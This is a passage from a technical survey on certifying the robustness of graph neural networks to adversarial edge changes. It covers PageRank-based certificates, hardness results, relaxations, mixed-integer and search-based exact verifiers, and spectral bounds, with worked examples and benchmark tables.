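4. At each node $v$, select the $b_v$ outgoing edges with the largest positive gains, or fewer if fewer are positive. These edges form the new $W$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $W$ stops changing. The worst-case margin of $t$ is then $-(1-\alpha)x_t$.

The fraction in step 3 is the average value of $x$ among the nodes that $i$ currently points to. Adding an edge helps the attacker if it leads to a node with a value above this average, and deleting one helps if it leads to a node with a value below it. The factor $1-2A_{ij}$ gives the correct sign because it is +1 for an edge missing from the original graph and −1 for an existing one.

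In the example, the rewards are −0.2 at $t$, −1 at a, and +1 at b and c. On the clean graph, the linear system gives $x_a=-6.67$, $x_b=x_c=6.67$ and $x_t=-5.87$. The average value among the nodes $t$ points to is −6.67, so adding either t→b or t→c has a gain of 13.33. If $b_t=1$, the algorithm adds one of them, say t→b. On the new graph $x_t=-0.2$, and the two edges still have equal gains. Swapping them would not increase $x_t$, so the algorithm stops with a margin of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. If $b_t=2$, it adds both edges at once, $x_t$ rises to 1.69, and the margin is −0.25.

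### Why local budgets keep the problem easy

A random walker's expected future reward at node $v$ doesn't depend on how it got there. The best edges to flip at $v$ therefore depend only on future rewards, and a better choice at one node never makes another node's value worse for the attacker. Without a global budget, the attacker can use each node's full local budget.

Steps 1 to 4 do not use the target $t$, so for a given pair of classes the same changed graph is the worst one for every node. One run per ordered pair of classes is therefore enough to certify the whole graph, or 42 runs for the seven classes of Cora-ML and 30 for the six of Citeseer. When the attacker has a global budget, certifying nodes one by one usually overstates the attacker's power, but not for nodes with the same predicted class and the same strongest rival under attack, because they share a worst graph. Nodes with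 different pairs of classes may still have different worst graphs.

Policy iteration needs few rounds in practice. *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank* (Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers, 2011) tested it on more than 200 million small random graphs, and it never needed more rounds than there were fragile edges. The paper also proved a polynomial bound on the number of rounds for a fixed probability of jumping back. The bound that Bojchevski and Günnemann cite grows slightly faster than the square of the number of nodes, although they state that the number of rounds does not depend on the size of the graph.

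### Why a global budget makes it hard

With a global budget, each change at one node leaves the attacker fewer changes to make elsewhere. The best places for those changes depend on how often a walker from $t$ visits each node, and every change alters those frequencies.

Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this version is hard by showing that it contains the Link Building problem, which is to choose the $k$ new links to a page that raise its PageRank the most. Olsen (2010) had proved in *Maximizing PageRank with new Backlinks* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in time polynomial in both the size of the graph and the precision required. Olsen also proved that the problem is W[1]-hard, which means that, under standard assumptions, the running time cannot be a fixed power of the graph's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on $k$. Even small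 budgets therefore require a lot of computation on large graphs.

The reduction from Link Building to certification assigns a reward of 1 to the chosen page and 0 to all others, makes all missing links to that page fragile, and sets the global budget to $k$. The random walk in this reduction restarts at a random node, whereas the walk in a certificate restarts at the target node. The hardness result still applies because adding a new target with fixed links to every other node and no incoming links has the same effect as restarting at a random node.

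### A lower bound for global budgets

For global budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin. They first give each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$ an auxiliary node of its own. A walker leaving $i$ picks one of its $d_i$ fixed and fragile edges at random. If it picks a fragile edge, it moves to the auxiliary node, and what happens next depends on the attacker's setting:

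- If the edge is on, the walker continues to $j$ with probability $\alpha$, as it would along any other edge.
- If the edge is off, the walker returns to $i$, gives back the reward it has just collected there and picks again.

The detour does not change the total reward, so switching an edge off is equivalent to deleting it. For a node with ten fragile edges, the attacker now makes ten separate on-or-off choices instead of choosing one of 1,024 possible actions.

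This version can be written as a linear program. Its variables are the flow $x_i$ through each node, meaning how often the walker is there (now including returns from switched-off edges), and the flow through each fragile edge in its on and off settings. Every fragile edge at $i$ carries the same flow, $x_i/d_i$. Dividing the flow through the flipped edges at $i$ by this amount therefore counts the flips, so a local budget is a linear constraint. A global count has to add up flips at nodes with different flows, which requires products of variables. The relaxation avoids these products by replacing $x_i$ with a fixed upper bound $\bar x_i$:

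$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal F}\frac{d_i}{\bar x_i}\,f_{ij}\le B.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of fragile edges, and $f_{ij}$ is the flow through edge $(i,j)$ in its flipped setting. Each flip at $i$ now counts as $x_i/\bar x_i$ toward the budget instead of 1. Since this ratio is never more than 1, the program covers every attack within the real budget and usually some that exceed it. Its result is therefore a valid lower bound, though no longer exact.

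In the example, the flow through $t$ peaks at 0.45 when both fragile edges are off and falls to 0.15 when both are on. Each addition therefore counts as only a third of a change, and a global budget of one allows both. The program returns −0.25 and fails to certify robustness to a single change, although the true worst case is 0.03. Adding a local budget of one at $t$ restores the exact answer. The global constraint is thus most useful when combined with local ones.

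The quality of the result depends on $\bar x_i$, which Bojchevski and Günnemann propose to compute by policy iteration, with a reward of 1 at node $i$ and 0 elsewhere. But this maximises the node's PageRank, which leaves out the returns from switched-off edges. For $t$ it gives 0.15 instead of 0.45. The program would then deduct too much of the budget for each flip and wrongly report a margin of at least 0.31 after one change. Dividing the PageRank by the smallest share of edges at $i$ that can be on, here one third, corrects the error. Their cruder alternative bound already includes this factor. If their experiments used the uncorrected value, the certified ratios for global budgets may be too high.

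Integer programming can still give exact answers, but the computation required can grow exponentially. In *A Note on Valid Inequalities for PageRank Optimization with Edge Selection Constraints*, Yang, Liao and colleagues (2024) use the easy, unconstrained problem to derive stronger constraints for such programs. Their goal is to raise one node's PageRank, not to compute certificates.

### Results on citation graphs

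The experiments set each node's local budget relative to its number of edges $d_v$:

$$b_v=\max(d_v-11+s,\;0).$$

At strength $s=6$, the attacker can change edges only at nodes with at least six edges, which excludes most nodes in Citeseer. At $s=10$, the attacker can make up to $d-1$ additions and deletions in total at a node with $d$ edges.

The attacker also cannot remove the edges of a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that keeps the graph connected. The certified ratios therefore apply to an attacker who can never isolate a node. Bojchevski and Günnemann fix the tree's edges to simplify the theory and say that the condition can be relaxed, but it protects a large part of a sparse graph. In Citeseer's largest component, the tree contains 2,109 of the 3,668 edges, or 57%.

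Within these limits, the method certified many more nodes when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. The PPNP variant was more robust than two simpler methods that the same certificate covers. Feature propagation, which averages node features over the graph before classifying them, was almost as accurate as the variant (82% against 83%). Label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges and ignores the features, reached 73% accuracy and was clearly less robust.

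Lowering $\alpha$ made the network considerably more robust and changed its accuracy by at most 0.5%. In the worked example, $\alpha=0.3$ leaves a margin of 0.04 after both edges are added, so a budget of two is certified as well. The target's own score has a weight of at least 70% instead of 15%. Part of the extra robustness comes from relying less on the graph, as with heavy smoothing noise, and at $\alpha=0$ the network would ignore the edges.

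Nodes were also more robust if most of the nodes within two steps belonged to the same class. An attacker who deletes edges around such a node mostly redirects the walker to other nodes that support the prediction.

Adding a global budget to the local budgets increased the number of certified nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested this on 150 random nodes per graph, because the linear program depends on the target node and needs a separate run for each rival class. The running time grew linearly with the number of edges. Policy iteration took much less computation overall. With 10,000 fragile edges, it finished in a few rounds and a few seconds on a 20-core machine, and it took about as long on random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes.

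### Training on the worst-case margin

The same calculation can be used during training to make a network more robust. The worst graph changes whenever the network's weights do, so computing the loss requires solving an optimisation problem. Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum, allows the training step to treat the current worst graph as fixed. The gradient of the worst-case margin with respect to the per-node scores is then the set of PageRank weights on that graph, which policy iteration has already found.

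Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two losses. One puts the worst-case margins into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of the clean ones. The other keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for each labelled node $v$ whose worst-case margin $m^*_{y,c}(v)$ against a rival is below a chosen value $M$:

$$\sum_{c\neq y}\max\left(0,\;M-m^*_{y,c}(v)\right).$$

The attacker used in training could remove edges at strength 10. At this strength the budget imposes no real limit, because every node has at least one edge in the protected tree, so the attacker can remove every edge outside it. The share of certified nodes rose by around 13% at that strength, and by less at others. On Citeseer the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.70 with ordinary training to 0.72 with the first loss and 0.73 with the second. The first loss led to more certified nodes. Training at strength 6 gave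 the same F1 score but less robustness overall.

### Which models and attacks the method covers

The method requires that the edges affect the margin only through PageRank. An ordinary graph convolutional network doesn't meet this requirement because it has a ReLU between its layers. One reviewer of Bojchevski and Günnemann's paper considered the techniques very hard to extend beyond PPNP. Exact certificates for ordinary message-passing networks, such as those in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), use a different kind of search.

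The guarantee for PPNP covers only evasion, because poisoned edges would also change the trained scores. Label propagation has no trained weights and takes its per-node scores directly from the known labels, so its certificate also covers poisoned edges, as long as the attacker doesn't change those labels.

The edges are directed, and the local budget at $v$ counts only the edges that leave it. In an undirected graph, one changed edge affects the choices at both ends, so the attacker can no longer optimise each node separately. Treating every undirected edge as two directed ones, and doubling any global budget, keeps the certificate valid, because the directed attacker can do everything the undirected one can. But the algorithm's attack may flip only one direction of an edge, so a failed certificate no longer proves that an undirected attack exists. The same limitation applies to the citation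 graphs in the experiments if their links are undirected. A spectral bound on the same model avoids searching for the worst graph, but it is not exact.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) generalises this certificate and others to threat models that weight edge additions and deletions differently. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same policy iteration algorithm to check explanations of APPNP's predictions. Each explanation is a small part of the graph that accounts for a prediction, and the algorithm searches the rest of the graph for edge changes that would invalidate the explanation.

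## Certifying by bounding or solving an optimisation problem

Policy iteration can find the worst graph for a PageRank-based network because changing edges only affects how the network mixes fixed scores. In an ordinary graph neural network, changing an edge also alters the representations that other edges carry in the next layer. This makes finding the worst graph a much harder optimisation problem, and certifying robustness requires solving it or proving a lower bound on its optimal value.

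### Edges that multiply activations

Take a network in which each node adds up its neighbours' representations. With $A_{uv}$ for the edge from $u$ to $v$ and $h_v^{(l)}$ for the representation of node $v$ after layer $l$, the worst-case margin is the minimum of $h_{t,y}^{(L)}-h_{t,c}^{(L)}$ over all allowed graphs and rival classes $c$, subject to

$$h_v^{(l)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(l)}\sum_u A_{uv}\,h_u^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\right)$$

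at every node and layer (usually without the ReLU in the last). In the first layer the features are known numbers, so the sum is linear in the edges. In the second layer, $A_{uv}$ multiplies $h_u^{(1)}$, which itself depends on other edges. Products of unknowns make the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a graph that no small change makes worse, although a worse one exists elsewhere. In a graph convolutional network the weights also depend on node degrees, so deleting one edge strengthens the others.

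*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that checking robustness is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every graph unless P = NP. In the proof, a target node has neighbours with values such as 3, 5, 8 and −11. The first layer computes the ReLU of their sum and the ReLU of its negative. The second layer adds these two numbers to get the absolute value of the sum, then compares it with one half. On the clean graph the sum is 5. To flip the prediction, the attacker must delete edges until the remaining values cancel exactly, as 3, 8 and −11 do. Finding such a selection among many numbers is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The second layer uses only the target's own values, so on-off edges and ReLUs make the problem hard even without the products.

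### Bounding every value in turn

The cheapest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic, which computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* gives an example with five possible neighbours of one node:

| Neighbour | Edge | Range of its value |
|---|---|---|
| a | fixed | 0 to 1 |
| b | can be deleted | 2 to 3 |
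| c | can be deleted | 3 to 5 |
| d | can be added | −3 to 4 |
| e | can be added | −2 to 2 |

A simple method ignores the budget and lets the attacker choose any combination of edges. If the attacker can change only one edge, the ranges are much narrower:

| Aggregation | Range without a budget | Range with one change |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 to 15 | 2 to 13 |
| Maximum | −3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Mean | −1.67 to 3.33 | 0.5 to 3.25 |

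For example, adding d gives the lowest mean after one change, (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The budget-aware rule for sums comes from *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

The ranges then pass through the weights and the ReLU to the next layer. The prediction is certified if the predicted class's lowest possible final score is above the highest possible score of every other class. The bound is often too loose to certify a prediction, because it lets every node use the whole budget and every value take its worst case independently.

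Lu and colleagues avoid some of this looseness by applying the weights before adding up the neighbours, which works for sums and means but not for maxima. Suppose an uncertain edge carries the values (4, 4) and the next step subtracts the second from the first. Bounding the two values separately puts each between 0 and 4, so their difference lies between −4 and 4. Subtracting first gives 0 whether or not the edge exists.

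### Straight lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxations keep track of how values depend on one another, but they need linear bounds on the ReLU. Suppose the input $x$ of one neuron lies between −2 and 6. The output $y$ is 0 up to $x=0$ and equals $x$ from there on. The tightest linear bounds are

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le 0.75x+1.5.$$

The upper line joins the ends of the curve, at (−2, 0) and (6, 6). At $x=0$ the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1.5, although the true output is 0. If the input range does not include zero, the ReLU is linear over that range and the relaxation is exact, which is why narrow ranges help so much.

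*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) keeps only one lower line per neuron to limit the number of inequalities. It proves that $y\ge x$ leaves the smaller area when the upper end of the range is at least as far from zero as the lower end, and that otherwise $y\ge 0$ does. In this example the area is 8 with $y\ge x$ and 24 with $y\ge 0$, compared with 6 for both lines together.

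Their method describes each value by linear inequalities in the input features (a polyhedron). In one of their examples, two classes have scores of 1.5 and 2.5, and the attacker may flip one feature. Interval arithmetic gives the ranges 1 to 2 and 1.5 to 3, which overlap, so it cannot certify the prediction. But the difference between the scores is half the sum of two features that are both 1, so one flip leaves it at 0.5 or more.

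This certificate covers only changes to features, with the graph fixed. The journal version that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 has the same scope. Message passing on a fixed graph multiplies by known numbers, so the inequalities can be propagated through it exactly. When the edges are uncertain, those numbers are unknown, as are the values they multiply.

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) does cover uncertain edges, using polynomials instead of straight lines. For example, if an edge variable $a$ is either 0 or 1, the product $a(1-a)$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between 0 and 1. Writing $a=(1+\alpha)/2$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 turns the product into $(1-\alpha^2)/4$, which lies between 0 and 0.25. The result is still not exact because it also allows fractional values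 of $a$.

The method handles the symmetric normalisation of a standard graph convolutional network, several message-passing steps and any activation function that acts on each number separately. Its running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain edges. But multiplying two sets roughly multiplies their numbers of terms, so the description can grow quickly with depth. This method and Chen and colleagues' method are both forms of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of possible inputs instead of single inputs.

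### Branch and bound for deleted edges

Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, handle the degree-dependent weights by optimising over the propagation matrix $\hat A$ itself. They work out which values each entry can take within the budget. If two linked nodes have four neighbours each, the edge between them has weight 1/5. If each node may lose up to two edges, this weight can rise to 1/3, or drop to 0 if the attacker deletes the edge. The relaxed problem allows every value from 0 to 1/3, with further constraints on each row and on the whole matrix.

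The products remain. A standard relaxation replaces the product $z=ah$ with linear inequalities. For $a$ between 0 and 1 and $h$ between 0 and 6, they are

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge h+6a-6,\qquad z\le 6a,\qquad z\le h.$$

At $a=0.5$ and $h=3$ the true product is 1.5, but the inequalities allow anything from 0 to 3. They are exact only at the ends of the ranges. Branch and bound therefore splits a range, say at $a=0.5$, solves a linear program for each half, and keeps splitting the undecided parts. The search can stop when its lower bound on the worst-case margin rises above zero or its upper bound falls below zero.

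Zügner and Günnemann certified up to twice as many nodes as with a standard linear relaxation. On Cora-ML, about 80% of the runs ended within 50 iterations, though finding the exact optimum could take infinitely many. The budgets allowed between one and ten deletions in total, with at most five at any node. They report that a single edge could change the predictions for up to 11% of nodes, presumably with a different edge for each node.

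Training on attacked graphs did not improve provable robustness. The only training method that consistently improved it was one Zügner and Günnemann had designed a year earlier for attacks on features.

### Dual and convex-envelope bounds for whole graphs

In graph classification, any edge in the graph can affect the result, and undirected edges link the attacker's choices at different nodes. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificate for this task with both local and global budgets.

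One of their tools is Lagrange dualisation, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. Any non-negative penalty weight on a budget gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case margin, so the method can search for the weights that give the highest bound and stop at any point with a valid result. Without the constraints that link the nodes, the problem splits into a separate, much easier problem for each node. For a fixed number of neighbours, sorting the possible edges by their effect shows which ones the attacker should change.

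The other tool is the convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds the original. For $-x^2$ between 0 and 2, it is the straight line $-2x$. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search cannot get stuck at a worse one. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, this second bound combines the envelope with linear bounds on the ReLU and improves the result using conjugate gradients, a standard optimisation method.

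Jin and colleagues' certificate covers added and deleted edges, but only in shallow networks. Schuchardt and colleagues describe the certified network as a single graph convolution followed by a linear layer and an average over all nodes, while the NeurIPS meta-review also mentions two-layer networks. Jin and colleagues also devised an attack, and the reviewers noted that its results often came close to the certified bound, so in those cases neither could be far from the true worst case. Ladner and colleagues point out that the certified network normalises by the degree of only one of the two linked nodes, so the guarantee does not apply to the standard version.

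Edge counts can also exaggerate a change. Renumbering a graph's nodes alters many entries of the adjacency matrix but leaves the graph the same. Jin, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats*, instead measure a distance between graphs that accounts for such equivalences. The resulting budgets do not translate directly into numbers of edges.

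### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Hojny and colleagues require every edge variable to be 0 or 1. The inequalities for a product are then exact, since they force $z=0$ when $a=0$ and $z=h$ when $a=1$. Adding a binary variable for each neuron makes the encoding of the ReLU exact too. The result is a mixed-integer program, which a general-purpose solver can in principle solve exactly.

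The solver first allows fractional edges and then branches on them, so tight ranges still save time. For example, at $a=0.5$ and $h=3$, narrowing the range of $h$ from $[0, 6]$ to $[2, 4]$ narrows the possible range of the product from $[0, 3]$ to $[1, 2]$. Hojny and colleagues tighten the ranges using the original neighbours and the budget. They can do this again during the search, once the solver has fixed some edges and used part of the budget. In their illustration, the budget narrows the range for one value from $[-9, 9]$ to $[-4, 9]$, and the range narrows to $[-1, 4]$ after the solver has fixed four edges.

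The experiments used GraphSAGE, a message-passing network, with sum aggregation. For node classification on Cora and Citeseer, the network had two layers with 32 hidden values per node. The attacker could delete up to ten edges, with at most five at any node. The time limit was 30 minutes, but the solver settled every case almost instantly.

Graph classification was slower. The network had three layers with 16 hidden values per node, and the attacker could add and delete edges, up to 10% of the graph's edge count. The time limit was two hours. The compounds in MUTAG average 18 atoms, and ENZYMES contains 600 protein graphs averaging 33 nodes.

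| Solver and bounds | ENZYMES: solved out of 5,915 | Average time | MUTAG: solved out of 1,589 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, no budget in the bounds | 5,579 | 606 s | 1,575 | 680 s |
| SCIP, budget-aware bounds | 5,831 | 231 s | 1,589 | 196 s |
| Gurobi, no budget in the bounds | 5,892 | 86 s | 1,589 | 35 s |
| Gurobi, budget-aware bounds | 5,895 | 75 s | 1,589 | 60 s |

A case counts as solved if the solver either proves robustness or finds an attack. Only 44 (3%) of the MUTAG cases were robust, compared with 3,549 (60%) of the ENZYMES cases. Tighter bounds slowed Gurobi on MUTAG because most cases there require finding an attack rather than proving robustness. Repeating the tightening during the search made little difference overall, but cut the average time for robust MUTAG cases by 29%.

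The 60% for ENZYMES is a weaker guarantee than it looks, partly because the solver checked only one of the five rival classes. The local budget also limited which edges could change. Each node's budget was its degree minus the highest degree in the graph, plus two, so only nodes with the highest degree or one less could gain or lose edges. Since changing an undirected edge requires budget at both ends, edges could be added or removed only between two such nodes.

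The table also leaves out 85 ENZYMES cases and 291 MUTAG cases, mostly or entirely because the solvers gave contradictory results. Lu and colleagues later avoided the Gurobi version because a bug can make it issue a false certificate, reporting that no attack exists when one does. Even an exact method's reliability therefore depends on its code and numerical precision.

### Solving one layer at a time

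*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* presents GNNev, an exact verifier that adds constraints one layer at a time, since a proof may not need them all. It starts with only the last layer, lets that layer's inputs take any values within their ranges, and uses a solver to check whether another class could outscore the predicted one. If none can, the prediction is certified, because the allowed values include every input the layer can actually receive. Otherwise GNNev adds the previous layer's constraints and checks again. If a solution remains once all layers are included, it is a real attack.

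This saves the most in node classification, where each earlier layer brings in many more nodes. The full program can have $N^2$ binary variables for the edges among $N$ nodes in the target's neighbourhood, plus many more continuous ones.

GNNev was the first exact verifier for maximum and mean aggregation, and it also covers changed features. It handles additions and deletions within a chosen list of fragile edges. In the node-classification tests with additions, this list contained only a few sampled missing edges per node, so the certificates do not cover other additions.

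With three layers, sum aggregation and up to two deletions, GNNev resolved every prediction within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer. The mixed-integer method with Gurobi was slower on most of these predictions and did not solve five Citeseer nodes within the 300-second limit. The two were closer on ENZYMES, where GNNev was faster on 54.8% of the cases that could be solved. GNNev was slower on two fraud-detection graphs built from Amazon and Yelp reviews, where the ranges for sums widened considerably with each layer.

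### Quick tests inside a search

General-purpose solvers do not know that their variables describe a graph. RobLight, the verifier by Lu and colleagues, replaces them with a search designed for graph neural networks:

1. Mark every edge that the attacker may change as undecided.
2. Run the network with all undecided edges as they were in the original graph. If the prediction has changed, this graph is an attack.
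3. Otherwise, compute ranges for all values over the graphs that are still possible. If the predicted class wins throughout, there is no attack in this part of the search.
4. If neither test gives an answer, choose an undecided edge, preferably close to the target. Repeat from step 2 with the edge flipped, and then with it unchanged.

Each test is fast but may return "unknown". The search as a whole is exact because the tests always give a definite answer once every edge is decided or the budget is used up. RobLight also stores the values at every node and recomputes only those that a changed edge can affect.

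The main comparison used networks with four layers and 32 hidden values per node. The attacker could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and each case had a limit of 300 seconds on one processor core. The last column gives the share of all cases that RobLight proved robust:

| Graph and aggregation | Solved by GNNev | Solved by RobLight | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | 75.0% | 99.9% | 63.0% |
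| Cora, maximum | 65.5% | 99.8% | 65.5% |
| Cora, mean | 69.0% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Citeseer, sum | 93.3% | 99.8% | 77.1% |
| Citeseer, maximum | 83.2% | 99.7% | 77.8% |
| Citeseer, mean | 88.4% | 99.9% | 77.1% |

With sum aggregation on Cora, RobLight averaged 0.22 seconds per solved case and GNNev averaged 23 seconds. The mixed-integer method with SCIP solved 82% of the Cora cases in an easier version with a single rival class, compared with 69% for GNNev and almost all for RobLight. Which of the two older methods performs better therefore depends on the network and the solver.

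RobLight can also compute the exact certified radius. For sum aggregation on Cora, 580 of the 2,708 predictions (21%) could be changed by deleting a single edge, and 1,447 (53%) could not be changed by any set of deletions. Another 17 were still undecided after ten minutes. The share of robust predictions partly reflects how sparse the graph is. Edges are directed, a paper has two incoming edges on average, and deletions cannot affect the prediction for a paper that has none.

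Robustness was lower in graph classification. RobLight was tested on a four-layer network with sum aggregation, with a total budget of one to five edge additions and deletions and a time limit of ten minutes. It solved all 1,128 MUTAG cases and 99% of the 3,600 ENZYMES cases, but proved only about 5% of the MUTAG cases and 4% of the ENZYMES ones robust.

### When there is no certificate

The methods differ in what a user learns about a prediction that they fail to certify:

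| Method | Networks | Changes to edges | Result without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann | graph convolutional | deletions | no decision |
| Jin and colleagues | one or two graph convolutions, whole graphs | additions and deletions | no decision, unless the separate attack succeeds |
| Ladner and colleagues | graph convolutional, several layers | edges marked as uncertain | no decision |
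| Hojny and colleagues | GraphSAGE with sums | deletions for nodes, both for whole graphs | an attack or a time-out |
| GNNev | GraphSAGE with sums, maxima or means | both, within a chosen list | an attack or a time-out |
| RobLight | message passing with sums, maxima or means | both, within a chosen list | an attack or a time-out |

The bilinear method makes no decision even when its upper bound is below zero, because the propagation matrix it found may not correspond to any actual graph. An exact solver returns a specific changed graph, and running the network on that graph confirms the attack.

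Such an attack can be impossible in practice. In tests with mean aggregation on MUTAG, GNNev found that changing one edge was enough to produce a false positive in 12.7% of cases. But the edges in MUTAG are chemical bonds, and changing one can leave a structure that is not a valid molecule. Removing impossible changes from the fragile list would make the certificate more relevant and shorten the search.

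A proof that no attack exists is harder to check than an attack. Mixed-integer methods can in principle record the steps of their proof for a separate program to verify, but RobLight cannot.

### Where running time explodes

The number of edges the attacker can change affects the running time most. In one test with sum aggregation on Cora, RobLight needed about $2^{0.29(m+1)}$ steps for $m$ such edges, and each step took roughly 0.005 milliseconds. At that rate, 50 edges take about 28,000 steps and 0.14 seconds, while 100 edges take about 650 million steps and almost an hour.

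Depth makes the problem harder because each layer enlarges the target's receptive field. Edge additions make it harder still for node classification, because they can bring any node into that field, and Cora alone has about 7.3 million possible directed edges. This is why most exact tests on citation graphs allow only deletions, while randomised smoothing can cover additions anywhere because it does not need to search through them.

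Lu and colleagues called the scalability of exact verification "still extremely limited". They knew of no tool with reported results beyond four layers and 32 hidden values per node.

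## Spectral bounds on the effect of changed edges

A spectral bound uses the spectral norm to measure the change in the propagation matrix, and gives an upper limit on how far the network's output can move under any change of that size. Unlike exact verification, it needs no search. The bound is loose because the norm is a single number that doesn't identify which nodes the attack reaches.

### Eigenvalues and graph filters

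Let $S$ be a symmetric propagation matrix, such as $\hat A$ in a graph convolutional network. An eigenvector of $S$ is a pattern of node values that $S$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the chain of papers a–b–c, with self-loops,

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/\sqrt6&0\\1/\sqrt6&1/3&1/\sqrt6\\0&1/\sqrt6&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Pattern over a, b, c | Eigenvalue | Factor after two steps | Factor under PageRank, $\alpha=0.85$ |
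|---|---|---|---|
| $(\sqrt2,\ \sqrt3,\ \sqrt2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,\ 0,\ -1)$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.26 |
| $(\sqrt3,\ -2\sqrt2,\ \sqrt3)$ | −1/6 | 1/36 | 0.13 |

Any set of values for the three papers is a sum of these patterns. Message passing preserves the pattern in which neighbours have similar values and shrinks the others.

A graph filter adds up the results of different numbers of message-passing steps, with a coefficient $c_k$ for $k$ steps:

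$$h(S)=\sum_k c_k S^k,\qquad h(\lambda)=\sum_k c_k\lambda^k.$$

A graph filter multiplies each eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $h(\lambda)$, the filter's frequency response. One step of message passing has the response $\lambda$, and two steps have $\lambda^2$. Personalised PageRank, in the symmetric form of the original PPNP, is the filter $(1-\alpha)(I-\alpha S)^{-1}$, in which $S^k$ has the coefficient $c_k=(1-\alpha)\alpha^k$.

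### From edge counts to spectral norms

The attack changes the propagation matrix from $S$ to $\tilde S$, and $\Delta=\tilde S-S$ is the difference. We first take $S$ to be the plain adjacency matrix. Flipping the pair $i,j$ sets $\Delta_{ij}$ and $\Delta_{ji}$ both to $+1$ or both to $-1$. Multiplying a vector by $\Delta$ swaps its values at $i$ and $j$, possibly with a change of sign, and sets all others to zero, so $\|\Delta\|_2=1$. With $k$ flips on disjoint pairs, each pair swaps separately and the norm is still 1.

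If all $k$ flips share a node $u$, a vector with a 1 at $u$ and zeros elsewhere becomes a vector with $\pm1$ at $k$ nodes. Its length grows from 1 to $\sqrt k$, which is the most that this $\Delta$ can stretch any vector. For ten flips:

| Position of the ten flips | $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ |
|---|---|
| ten disjoint pairs | 1 |
| all at one node | 3.16 |
| all pairs among five nodes | 4 |

For $k$ edge flips, the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix is at most $\sqrt{2k}$. It is also at most the largest number of flips at any one node, so a local budget of $b$ flips per node limits the norm to $b$, however large the global budget is.

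With degree normalisation, edges at well-connected nodes have smaller weights, so flipping one has less effect. A flip also changes the degrees of both endpoints, and therefore the weights of all their other edges. When the attacker links b to the isolated paper z, the new edge has weight 0.35, z's self-loop drops from 1 to 0.5, b's drops from 0.33 to 0.25, and the edges a–b and b–c drop from 0.41 to 0.35. Together these changes give $\|\Delta\|_2\approx0.70$.

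Deleting the only edge between two nodes that have no other neighbours gives a norm of 1. Adding an edge between two nodes with 99 neighbours each, in an equally dense part of a graph, gives a norm of about 0.01. A budget of one edge can therefore correspond to very different spectral budgets.

### Weyl's inequality and its limits

Weyl's inequality states that no eigenvalue moves by more than the norm of the change. With the eigenvalues of both matrices in descending order,

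$$|\lambda_i(\tilde S)-\lambda_i(S)|\le\|\Delta\|_2\quad\text{for every } i.$$

With z included, the chain has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.5 and −0.17 before the attack and 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25 after it. The largest shift is 0.5, within the limit of 0.70.

A bound on how much the eigenvalues change does not guarantee that a prediction stays the same, because eigenvalues don't identify individual nodes. If an attacker swaps the neighbours of two nodes, every eigenvalue stays the same, but the predictions for both nodes may change.

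The eigenvectors also matter, and they can be very sensitive to small changes. If two eigenvalues are 0.500 and 0.501, a change of norm 0.001 can rotate their eigenvectors by 32 degrees. *Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the filter as a whole compensates for this instability, contrary to some researchers' inference that sensitive eigenvectors make spectral filters unstable. A smooth filter multiplies two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues by nearly the same factor, so how the node values divide between them has little effect on the output.

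Levie, Isufi and Kutyniok (2019) proved in *On the Transferability of Spectral Graph Filters* that, for a large class of filters, the change in the filter is at most a constant times the change in the graph. The constant is hard to interpret, and the bound holds only for sufficiently small changes to the graph. Polynomial filters have a simpler bound that holds for changes of any size.

### Bounds for filters

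For two steps of message passing, the change splits exactly into two terms, $\tilde S^2-S^2=\tilde S\Delta+\Delta S$. For $k$ steps there are $k$ terms:

$$\tilde S^k-S^k=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\tilde S^{\,j}\,\Delta\,S^{\,k-1-j}.$$

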